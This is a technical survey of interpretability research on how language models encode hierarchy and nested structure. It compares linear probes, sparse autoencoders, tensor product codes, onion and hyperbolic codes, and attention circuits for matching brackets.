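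Nava and Wyart found this pattern in Gemma 2B's output vectors and in word2vec, a method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence without processing sentences. A taxonomy in the output vectors is therefore not evidence of a mechanism for handling hierarchy. Such evidence has to come from the layers where the model computes.

### From child to parent in the middle layers

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines those layers with a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, it can also handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

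Given the prompt "Osaka is part of", the method takes the vector s at the end of "Osaka" in one layer and the vector o for "Japan" in a later layer. It approximates the model's computation of o from s as Ws + b. Each entry of the matrix W is the rate at which one entry of o changes with one entry of s, averaged over many examples, so W comes from the model's computation and not from a probe trained on labels. Sakata and colleagues compute a separate W for each domain and each level of the hierarchy, such as one from cities to countries and another from countries to regions.

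They then apply an approximate inverse of W to the vectors for "Japan", which gives a direction that children of Japan should share. To classify a new place, they choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the place's vector. To test whether the direction affects the model's predictions, they edit the child's vector at every layer by subtracting the old parent's direction and adding the new parent's. They count the edit as a success if the new parent becomes more likely than the old one, even if a third answer is more likely than both.

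The test cases came from branches of the hierarchy that were not used to fit the maps. For example, the location maps were fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The table gives accuracy followed by the share of successful edits, both in per cent, on examples that all four models had answered correctly beforehand.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
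|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 / 63 | 69 / 14 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 65 | 53 / 12 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 55 | 62 / 19 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76 / 55 | 58 / 12 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 |

The scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Sakata and colleagues report the settings that gave high values on both measures. Still, on Llama 3.1 8B the method beat a linear classifier in every domain, even though the classifier had seen some of the test data. On persons, for example, the method scored 89 per cent and the classifier 63 per cent. Edits succeeded less often than decoding in every reported comparison. The gap was widest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the method identified 80 per cent of the parents but changed the answer in only 12 per cent of cases. Sakata and colleagues suggest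 that the representations behind that model's answers may not be linear.

The maps worked best when restricted to subspaces of 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,000 to 5,000, and these subspaces differed between domains. A map computed on one domain often still decoded parents in another, but edits based on it succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The probe apparently decodes information across domains that the model does not use.

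Sakata and colleagues also argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in each domain. They used a topological measure of distance to compare clouds of vectors, and it averaged 1.88 between domains and 4.87 between a domain and ordinary text. But only the domain vectors had passed through the inverted maps, so some of the difference may come from the method.

Reading each level with a separate map also doesn't guarantee a consistent tree, because nothing constrains the maps' outputs to agree. The method assigned the Chinese city of Leping to India as its country but to Eastern Asia as its region. It placed "dolphin" correctly among the cetaceans, but then among the fish.

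### Trees that a model traverses while reasoning

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used trees that exist only in the prompt, whereas a model could learn from its training text that Osaka is in Japan. Each prompt contained a binary tree of three or seven randomly numbered nodes, and the model had to find the shortest path between two nodes or through three nodes in turn. The 1,000 problems were split evenly between these two tasks. The study tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and three older Qwen chat models of similar sizes. The largest reasoning model solved 88.5 per cent of the problems, and the best chat model solved 17.9 per cent.

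Dawes and colleagues recorded the vectors at the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to their ten principal components, the directions in which they vary most. These components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. One probe maps the ten components to between two and five dimensions, where the distance between two nodes should equal their distance in the tree. A second probe finds a single direction that should give a node's depth.

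For the largest reasoning model, the distance probe's mean squared error was 0.40, or a typical error of about 0.6 edges. A probe with two dimensions did almost as well as one with five, and probes trained on five separate parts of the data found similar subspaces. Depth was much harder to read, with a correlation of at most 0.42 in any model and 0.37 in the largest reasoning model. On trees of depth three and four, the distance probe's correlation stayed high in the middle and later layers, but the depth probe's was only 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that predicting distance requires only the relative positions of nodes, while predicting depth requires a stable reference to the root.

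Unlike the structural probe, H-Probes fit plain distances, which can't match a branching tree exactly. This limitation doesn't apply to a shortest path, which has no branches. It can arise only when a route through three nodes doubles back and includes all the neighbours of a branching node.

A larger problem is that, on a shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals how many places apart they are in the answer. A probe that read only position in the answer would be exactly right on every correctly solved problem with two endpoints, which is half of the set. Dawes and colleagues' baseline can't rule this out, because shuffling the nodes of the true tree would make a position-only probe fail too. Position would also explain why distance transfers to deeper trees, and why the probe did worse on wrong answers, which needn't follow the tree's edges. It is therefore unclear from the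 study how much of the signal comes from position rather than the tree.

To test whether the models used these directions, Dawes and colleagues removed six of them (five for distance and one for depth) from layer 31 of the largest reasoning model and had it solve again the problems it had got right. They compared the damage with four other ablations:

- Six random directions served as the easiest baseline to beat.
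- Removing the six main components of the whole chain of thought lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the probe's directions, but shifted the output scores (logits) less.
- Removing the six main components of the node vectors did more damage than removing the probe's directions, on both measures.
- Removing the entire vector reduced accuracy to zero, although it shifted the output scores less than the probe's directions did.

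The comparison with the node vectors' own components matters most, because a researcher can find those components without knowing anything about the tree. The probe's directions lie within the ten largest components, so removing them was bound to delete much of the model's information about the nodes. Removing six random directions from within those ten would have been a fairer baseline. The ablation shows that the model needs this part of the space, but not that the hierarchy is the reason.

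Dawes and colleagues also applied the method to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another language model judged which earlier steps each reasoning step depended on, and new probes tried to recover the resulting graph. The correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model. Depth was now easier to read than distance, perhaps because later steps tend to be deeper. The ablations gave these losses, in percentage points, on problems the models had originally solved:

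| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Both | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The effect in the chat model is large. In the reasoning model, the difference between the distance and random ablations is about ten problems out of 364, and removing both sets of directions did less harm than removing the distance directions alone.

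Results on HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, were mixed. The depth probe reached a correlation of 0.91 and the distance probe 0.37. On the task of finding two nodes' common ancestor, the model kept 17 of its 33 correct answers after the probe ablation and 24 after a random ablation. But the probe ablation also corrected 16 wrong answers, so overall accuracy didn't change. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, by some of the same researchers, examines this gap between decoding a structure from a model and showing that the model uses it.

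### Hierarchy and sparse autoencoders

Unlike these methods, sparse autoencoders don't need someone to supply the tree, and researchers use them to find features that nobody has labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few feature vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature fires, usually with a linear map followed by a step that sets small or negative values to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature vector by that strength and adds up the results. The network is trained to reconstruct the activation vector accurately while using few features at once.

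Taxonomies are a problem for this design. Park and colleagues point out that if the mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector, the three features overlap heavily and may be hard to separate. They suggest looking instead for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal".

But training for sparsity discourages such a dictionary. Suppose that a is a unit vector for "animal", d is a perpendicular unit vector for what distinguishes dogs, and the activation x is a + d for dogs and a for other animals. With the features a and d, a dog activates both, for a total strength of 2. With the features a and (a + d)/√2, a dog activates only the second, at a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but sparsity favors the second because its total strength is lower. The encoder can compute the first feature's strength as (a − d)·x, which is 1 for other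 animals and 0 for dogs. The "animal" feature then means "animal other than a dog", though people who read the texts that activate it would probably still call it "animal".

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption and demonstrated it with spelling. One feature seemed to fire on words that begin with S but didn't fire on "short", because a feature for that word had absorbed the information. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem. A general feature's failure to fire is therefore poor evidence that the general concept is absent.

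*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective. It trains dictionaries of increasing size, each contained in the next, and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself. If the smallest dictionary in the example contains only the "animal" feature, its squared error on dogs is 1 when that feature fires and 2 when it doesn't. Absorption still reduces firing strength by 0.59, but it now increases this error by 1. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reduced absorption and isolated concepts better, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. It sorts features roughly from general to specific, but it doesn't recover the tree because it doesn't record which specific feature belongs under which general one.

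Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. They used matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm that picks the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After the encoder subtracts the animal component, the remainder is perpendicular to the animal vector. By Park and colleagues' theorem, the part that distinguishes mammals is also perpendicular to that vector. On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, this encoder recovered the structure more faithfully than standard autoencoders did. In a model that handles both images and text, it found features common to the two that standard autoencoders tended to miss. These tests provide little evidence about language models in particular. The decoder still sums feature vectors, so the method assumes that features are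 stored linearly. But each choice in the encoder depends on the ones before it, so the method no longer assumes that a single linear step can read them.

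## The case that nested structure is stored in non-linear or curved codes

The linear methods described so far recover much of the structure in sentences and taxonomies, but not all of it. Sakata and colleagues suspected that the code behind one model's answers about organisms wasn't linear. The second view extends that suspicion to nested structure in general. Its best argument is that a model has a fixed number of dimensions while nesting has no fixed depth, and a non-linear code can store several levels in a dimension where a linear code stores one.

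### A stack in a single number

A stack is a list in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. Open brackets form a stack, because a closing bracket has to match the most recent one. Suppose there are two kinds of bracket, written +1 and −1, and a network keeps its whole stack in one number s, which starts at zero. To push an item x, it sets s to x + s/2. Pushing −1 and then +1 gives first −1 and then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The four possible stacks of two items have four different values:

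| Top item | Second item | s |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The top item is the sign of s, so a single threshold at zero recovers it. The second item alternates down the table, so separating its two values would take three thresholds. A linear probe on one number has only one threshold, so it can classify at most three of the four stacks correctly. Yet s determines the second item exactly. Subtracting the top item from s and doubling the result gives the second item in all four cases. For s = 0.5, this is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. The formula (4s³ − 7s)/3 gives the same values.

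Pushing is a weighted sum, so a network could write this code with linear operations alone. Reading it requires a non-linear step, because the network has to determine the top item before it can remove it. In principle, the scheme extends to any depth, because the deeper items together can't outweigh the top one (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1). However, each further level requires more precision because it halves the gap between neighbouring values, and noise destroys the deepest items first.

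The linear alternative stores each level in a separate slot. The stack with +1 on top of −1 becomes the vector (+1, −1), and a linear probe can read either coordinate. Pushing moves every entry down one place, which is a matrix multiplication. This code needs as many dimensions as there are levels, and more if there are more kinds of bracket, but one stack of moderate depth still takes few dimensions. If three levels are enough for the clauses of European languages, a model with thousands of dimensions has little need to compress them into a single dimension. The bracket experiments in the next section include an example of a slot-like code in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The need to save dimensions is a stronger argument for non-linear codes when the model stores whole trees, which have many more positions than a stack has levels.

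### Roles, fillers and the cost of depth

The standard mathematical account of how vectors could hold such structures is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. It divides a structure into fillers (the elements) and roles (the positions they occupy), and gives each filler and each role a vector. Binding a filler f to a role r means forming their tensor product, the matrix frᵀ, whose entries are all the products of an entry of f and an entry of r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these matrices. A duck perched on a capybara becomes

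f_duck · r_topᵀ + f_capybara · r_bottomᵀ,

and swapping the animals now gives a different result. If the role vectors are perpendicular and of unit length, multiplying the matrix by r_top cancels the second term and leaves f_duck. This step, called unbinding, is linear. It also works exactly for role vectors that aren't perpendicular, provided they are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

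Both stack codes belong to this family. In the slot code, the role vectors are the coordinate axes. In the one-number code, the roles are the numbers 1 and 1/2, which are multiples of each other, so no linear operation can separate the items. Whether such a code is linearly readable therefore depends on whether the roles have enough dimensions to be independent.

Nesting greatly increases the number of dimensions this requires. In a binary tree, the natural role for "left child of the right child" is the tensor product of the vectors for "left" and "right", and each further level multiplies the size again. Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, calculate that with vectors of 128 entries, a memory for parse trees of depth five needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers. By comparison, BERT-large represents each token with a vector of 1,024 numbers.

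That figure applies when the role vectors are as large as the filler vectors. The role vectors for "left" and "right" need only two entries each to be independent, so the 32 leaves of a binary tree of depth five fit into 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers. The size still doubles with every level because the number of possible positions doubles. A stack has only one position per level, so five levels would take 5 × 128 = 640 numbers.

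Engineers avoid this growth with vector symbolic architectures, which compress each filler-role product back to the original size, but this makes the stored items interfere with each other. In Pence and colleagues' example, a vector of 128 entries that holds 1,000 bindings has a signal only about 0.36 times as strong as the noise. Their own design removes from each filler any component along the directions reserved for its context, then stores the result in a tensor of fixed order. This design has less interference, but it can only be used to check whether a given item is stored in a given place. Finding out which item is there requires trying the whole vocabulary.

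These designs show that a network of fixed width can't hold deep trees both exactly and in full, but not that it must use a non-linear code. Pence and colleagues' design tests each candidate by taking an inner product with the memory, and this is a linear reading with some noise. A linear probe on such a code would gradually lose accuracy as more items are stored, whereas on the one-number stack it fails at the second item even without noise.

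### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky proposed a way to design networks. Several papers from 2026 ask whether ordinary training produces the same structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, proceed in four steps:

1. They choose a set of roles for the input, such as each word's position counted from both ends of the sentence.
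2. They fit the filler vectors, the role vectors and one linear map so that the sum of tensor products, after the map, approximates the network's own vector.
3. They replace the network's vector with this approximation and check whether the output stays correct.
4. They subtract the term for one filler in one role, add a different term, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

In small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, the approximations preserved the correct output at least 97 per cent of the time on average. The larger test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. With roles suited to each task, replacing the model's vectors for the input with approximations at every layer reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Across 31 types of edit, the model's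 output changed as intended 90 per cent of the time. One edit moved "polite" from the object of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to its subject, and the model continued as if the sentence had described polite economists. Moving an entire relative clause worked 96 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that models use structured codes, but it is less informative about nesting. McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles as a list of labels, such as "adjective of the object", and left recursive roles, which build the role of a nested phrase from simpler roles, to future work. They also studied the vector at the full stop after a sentence in seven language models. Roles based on each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, approximated these vectors much better than roles based on its path through the dependency tree, so the vectors seem to record mainly word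 order.

For these complex sentences, a separately trained decoder reconstructed the sentence better from the approximation than from the model's own vector. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96 per cent with the approximation and 71 per cent with the model's vector. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vector is a noisy version of an ideal symbolic structure. But they computed the approximation from the actual words and their positions, so it could also restore details that the model's vector had lost.

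A good fit also does not show that the code is linear. The formula allows role vectors that depend on each other, so it covers the one-number stack as well as the slot code, and the networks that decoded the approximations were non-linear. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested linearity more directly. They point out that a linear probe for "the subject of this sentence" performs the same operation as unbinding. They constructed such probes from their fitted tensor products for six-digit sequences and for sentences like "the actor will see the chef", and these did about as well as probes trained in the usual way. Linear methods can therefore already read a tensor product code for flat structures with a few fixed roles.

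*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports a similar result for the small transformer trained on Othello games. Earlier linear probes used 192 separate directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. The new probe learns a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a map from the model's activation to a matrix that binds them. It matched the linear probes' 99 per cent accuracy with 57.5 per cent of their parameters. Compressing the 192 directions to the same size with a standard method that does not use the division into squares and states gave only 85 per cent accuracy.

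The learned vectors for squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours in the vector space were its neighbours on the board. The new probe could largely reconstruct the original 192 directions. A list of linear directions can therefore be accurate and still omit the structure that the directions share. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that the model itself computes tensor products, and they mention nested bindings only as a possible extension.

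A tensor product code can also appear non-linear when a probe has to generalize across words. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, performed the action in a sentence. Applied at the end of the sentence, the probes were about 98 per cent accurate for the pair of people they were trained on, but 28 per cent accurate for a new pair, well below chance.

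The tensor product formula predicts the failure to transfer. Exchanging the roles of doctor and nurse changes the code by (f_doctor − f_nurse)(r_agent − r_patient)ᵀ. The direction of this change depends on the two people, so it may be quite different for a teacher and a student. The formula doesn't explain why the score fell below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance score to the probing setup.

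### Onion codes and circular features

The clearest case of a trained network with a non-linear code resembles the one-number stack. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Every network repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences exactly.

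The smallest networks stored each symbol along its own direction, which was the same at every position, and encoded the position in the vector's size. The researchers call this an onion code. In their toy version, the state is the first symbol's vector plus 0.4 times the second's, 0.16 times the third's, and so on. The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts the corresponding vector, which leaves the second symbol's term as the largest. The arithmetic is the same as in the one-number stack, except that here the earliest item is the largest and comes out first.

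Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing the state to replace a symbol. The first edit assumes a separate linear subspace for each position, the second a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the third an onion code with a scale for each position. An edit succeeds if the network then produces exactly the altered sequence. The table shows, as percentages, how often each edit succeeded and how often two probes recovered the whole sequence from the state.

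| Size of state | Edit: one position | Edit: neighbouring pair | Edit: onion | Linear probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 | 92 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 | 97 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 | 100 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 100 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 |

For the two smallest sizes, the linear methods fail almost completely and the onion methods succeed, which refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis for these networks. But the larger networks learned linear codes, as the argument from space predicts. A linear code has to distinguish all 270 combinations of 30 symbols and nine positions, while an onion code needs only 30 directions. The onion edit also works on the larger networks, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network has no linear code.

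The form of the code depends on how the network will later read it, as well as on the space available. Networks trained without receiving their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence learned a more linear code in the same number of dimensions, and a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of sequences from a state of size 64. Without that feedback, a network can't easily remove symbols from its state one at a time.

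It is uncertain whether the onion codes found in small recurrent networks also occur in language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn them too, because they represent a very large number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test any transformers. Like the recurrent networks, a transformer receives its own outputs back as input, but it can also attend to the vectors at all earlier positions, so it doesn't need to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

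The best-known counterexample in language models is the circular representation of the days of the week. In a 2024 paper, Engels and colleagues found this circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that Mistral and Llama use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A linear probe can still identify the day, because each of the seven points lies further out in its own direction than any of the others, so seven linear scores suffice. But there is no single direction along which the week advances, and no fixed vector that moves every day forward by one, because that step is a rotation. As Csordás and colleagues recount, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah has argued that a feature may occupy several dimensions and still count as linear. By that definition, the circle isn't a counterexample.

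Neither case involves hierarchy. The days of the week have a cyclic order, and the recurrent networks stored flat lists. The spiral code for numbers, which the survey by Lee and colleagues lists among the counterexamples, doesn't involve hierarchy either. The onion code is more relevant because its main limitation, that it gives access to stored items only in a fixed order, would matter little for nesting. Brackets have to be matched in a fixed order anyway. The onion code shows that training can produce the kind of code a compressed stack would need, but not that any language model stores its clauses this way.

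### Hyperbolic and kernel probes

Two studies from 2021 looked for curved or non-linear codes of parse trees themselves. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* starts from the observation that trees fit poorly in ordinary flat space. The number of nodes in a binary tree doubles with each level, but the circumference of a flat circle grows only in proportion to its radius. At depth ten there are 1,024 nodes, and a circle of radius ten is about 63 units around, so nodes on different branches have to crowd together. Hyperbolic space is curved so that circumference grows exponentially with radius. A hyperbolic circle of radius ten has a circumference of 2π sinh(10), or about 69,000 units, so every branch has room to keep spreading, even in two dimensions.

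The probe first applies a linear map to BERT's vectors and then moves the results into the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius one. The distance between two points u and v in the ball is

arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

The denominator shrinks near the surface, so distances there become very large. The root of a tree fits near the centre and the leaves near the surface. The study found that this probe recovered parse trees from BERT better than flat probes did, and concluded that the geometry of BERT's syntax may not be flat.

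Sentences need curvature less than the comparison of circles suggests. Squared distances in flat space can reproduce any tree exactly with one dimension fewer than there are words, so a twenty-word sentence needs at most 19 dimensions, and BERT has hundreds. Hyperbolic space needs fewer dimensions, which matters for a taxonomy of thousands of concepts. The probe also adds the curvature itself, after an ordinary linear map, so a better score shows that hyperbolic distance suits the task but not that the model computes with it.

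*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* keeps the learned matrix B of the original structural probe and adds a kernel, a function that measures similarity as if the vectors had first passed through a non-linear map. The most successful kernel replaces the distance D = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ with a new one whose square is

2 − 2·exp(−D²/2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. The new distance grows almost in proportion to D for nearby words and levels off for distant ones. The number of learned parameters stays the same, so the probe can't do better merely by being larger. On multilingual BERT, attachment scores rose in all six languages, by between 2.6 points in Basque and 8.4 in Tamil. In English the score went from 58.0 to 62.8 per cent. The study concludes that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly.

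That conclusion doesn't follow. The kernel distance always increases when D increases, so both distances rank the word pairs in a sentence in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so the kernel and linear probes predict the same tree if they use the same matrix B. The probes differ in the matrix that training finds. Because the kernel distance levels off, errors on distant pairs influence training less, and B can fit the close pairs better.

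Hall Maudslay and colleagues obtained a larger improvement in English with a different training loss and no kernel. The kernel probe also did not consistently improve the rank correlation with the true tree distances, which was higher than the linear probe's in three languages and lower in three. Of the other non-linear kernels, the polynomial kernel lowered the attachment score in four of the six languages, and the sigmoid kernel lowered it in all six.

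The hyperbolic probe is the better evidence of the two because the objection doesn't apply to it. Its distance depends on how far each point lies from the centre as well as on how far apart the two points are, so it can rank pairs differently and produce a different tree.

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* suggests that its result may reflect how BERT's attention works. If all the mapped vectors have length one, the exponential in the kernel is proportional to exp((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)/σ²), which has the form of an attention weight. BERT may therefore arrange its vectors so that its attention heads can easily pick out syntactically close words. This explanation is plausible, but the score inside the exponential is an inner product of linearly mapped vectors, so a linear map can also expose any tree that attention can use in this way.

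### What a failed linear probe shows

In the kernel result, researchers inferred a non-linear code although a linear map was enough. A failed linear probe can lead to the same mistake, as the Othello model shows. Linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones but almost perfectly at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Let c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A piece belongs to the current player when ct is +1.

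If the model stores ct along one direction and t along another, the colour is their product, c = (ct)·t. A linear probe computes only weighted sums, so it can't recover the colour even though the vector fully determines it. Someone who had probed only for black and white would have reported that the model represents the board non-linearly.

The model also uses the recoded version. When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg added the linear directions for "mine" and "yours" to its activations, it predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board, with almost no errors.

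So before concluding that a code for trees is non-linear, a researcher would have to try other descriptions of the tree. Kulmizev and colleagues made a small start by comparing two annotation schemes. Changing the description does not fix every failure, though. In the one-number stack, a threshold at 1 shows whether both items are +1, and a threshold at −1 shows whether at least one of them is. But two thresholds cut a line into only three pieces, so no two yes-or-no questions can both be linearly readable and distinguish all four stacks.

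Failures of steering are even harder to interpret. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied vectors meant to change 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to build the vector pointed in similar directions and when positive and negative examples lay further apart along it. Braun infers that behaviours that can't be steered reliably often have non-linear representations, which one added vector can't approximate. The measurements would fit equally well if a label such as a personality trait covered several unrelated concepts, each represented linearly.

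Using a more flexible, general-purpose probe helps only a little. On the recurrent networks with a state of size 64, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences and a general-purpose neural network probe recovered 4 per cent. Only a probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 97 per cent.

Dawlah and colleagues found a related problem in a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. Linear probes couldn't recover who did what to whom from it, and neither could quadratic probes, which can multiply features, or probes with random non-linear features. Yet in one of the three models, removing that part at the person's name lowered accuracy on who-did-what questions from 99 to 74 per cent, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no specific effect. Even the failure of several kinds of probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't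 use the activations they tested.

Allowing any non-linear map creates the opposite problem, because the map can make a network appear to carry out an algorithm that it doesn't. To argue that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers often map its internal state to the algorithm's variables, exchange one variable between two runs, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions every network can be mapped to every algorithm. Roughly, the internal state still identifies the input, so a powerful enough map can work out the algorithm's variables by itself. They also tested language models with random weights, which couldn't identify the indirect object of a sentence. Their non-linear maps still passed the exchange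 test for that task 100 per cent of the time.

A claim that a model stores trees non-linearly needs a specific, restricted code that could have failed the test. The onion code meets this standard. Its edit uses one vector per symbol and a simple formula for the scale at each position. When the formula's two main parameters were fixed so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, the edit's success rate in networks of size 64 fell from 87 to 21 per cent. The full edit succeeded only 41 per cent of the time in networks of the same size that had learned a more linear code. An equivalent test for nested clauses would fit a stack code of this kind to a language model, change only the outer subject in "The cat that the fox chases moves", and check that "moves" changes while "chases" stays the same.

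## The case that attention circuits carry nesting, tested on brackets

A transformer can look back at the text, so it may not need to store a stack. To close a bracket correctly, it needs only the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. If an attention head finds that bracket and copies its type to the current position, the text itself serves as the stack. On the third view, nesting consists in these links between each position and the earlier token it attends to.

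### Finding the matching opener

In the string `( ) [ { }`, the next closing bracket has to be `]`, because only the square bracket is still open. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) designed a two-layer transformer that finds the correct closing bracket by comparing nesting depths, and it works at any depth up to a fixed maximum D.

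In the first layer, each position averages over all positions so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The result is the depth divided by the position number. The feed-forward block then converts the depth d into a point on a circle, v = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = arctan(d/(D + 2 − d)). The dot product of two such points is 1 if the depths are equal and smaller if they differ.

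In the second layer, a head at position i gives each position j up to i the score

20D²(vᵢ·vⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ,

where n is the length of the string and oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The head reads only the position with the highest score. The dot product raises the score of positions at the same depth, oⱼ raises that of opening brackets, and j/n settles ties in favour of the latest. For the final bracket in the example, with D = 2, the scores are:

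| Position | Bracket | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 82.2 |
| 2 | ) | 0 | 76.3 |
| 3 | [ | 1 | 82.6 |
| 4 | { | 2 | 74.4 |
| 5 | } | 1 | 81.0 |

The square bracket has the highest score. The round opening bracket has the same depth but comes earlier. The head copies the square bracket's type to the last position, where the feed-forward block can predict `]`.

This design still depends on geometry, because the depths lie along an arc in the residual stream and the head finds the opener by comparing points on it. Since sin θ rises steadily with d, a linear probe could put the depths in order. This view differs from the other two mostly in how much the vectors have to hold. Here each position holds a depth and a bracket kind, but not the contents of the stack.

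The number of entries a transformer needs per position grows with log k, where k is the number of bracket kinds, and doesn't grow with the maximum depth, D. A recurrent network needs on the order of D log k entries. Yao and colleagues trained both types of network on eight kinds of bracket with a maximum depth of ten. On strings longer than any in training, the transformer passed 90 per cent accuracy with vectors of 20 entries, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, needed 40. So the argument that limited space forces a network to compress its stack is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks.

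A trained model can contain something like the first step of this design. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained to have as few as one in a thousand nonzero weights, which makes their circuits easier to trace. In one of these circuits, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the context and writes the result, a measure of nesting depth, into the residual stream. A later head reads this value and applies a threshold, so it activates only inside nested lists.

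### Bounded and unbounded depth

Yao and colleagues describe another design, which judges whether a complete string is valid. Each layer matches opening brackets with neighbouring closing brackets, skipping any that earlier layers have matched. In `(())(()())`, an example from *The Transformer Cookbook*, the first layer matches the three inner pairs. This leaves `()()`, which the second layer matches. A final layer checks that no unmatched brackets remain, so the design needs D + 1 layers for a maximum depth of D.

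Both designs assume a maximum depth. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that without one, no fixed transformer can handle nesting in strings of every length. The proof first covers networks whose heads read only the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small share of the symbols in the right way can draw the heads' attention to them, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. If the first fifth of a string is fixed as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing ones, the middle still determines whether the string is balanced, but nearly all of it has no effect on the network's output.

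Ordinary attention spreads its weight over all positions. If the scores are bounded, the weight on any one of n positions shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the effect of changing the symbol there. But changing an early `(` to `[` can change which closing bracket is correct much later, so the network's accuracy in choosing between `)` and `]` falls to chance as strings get longer.

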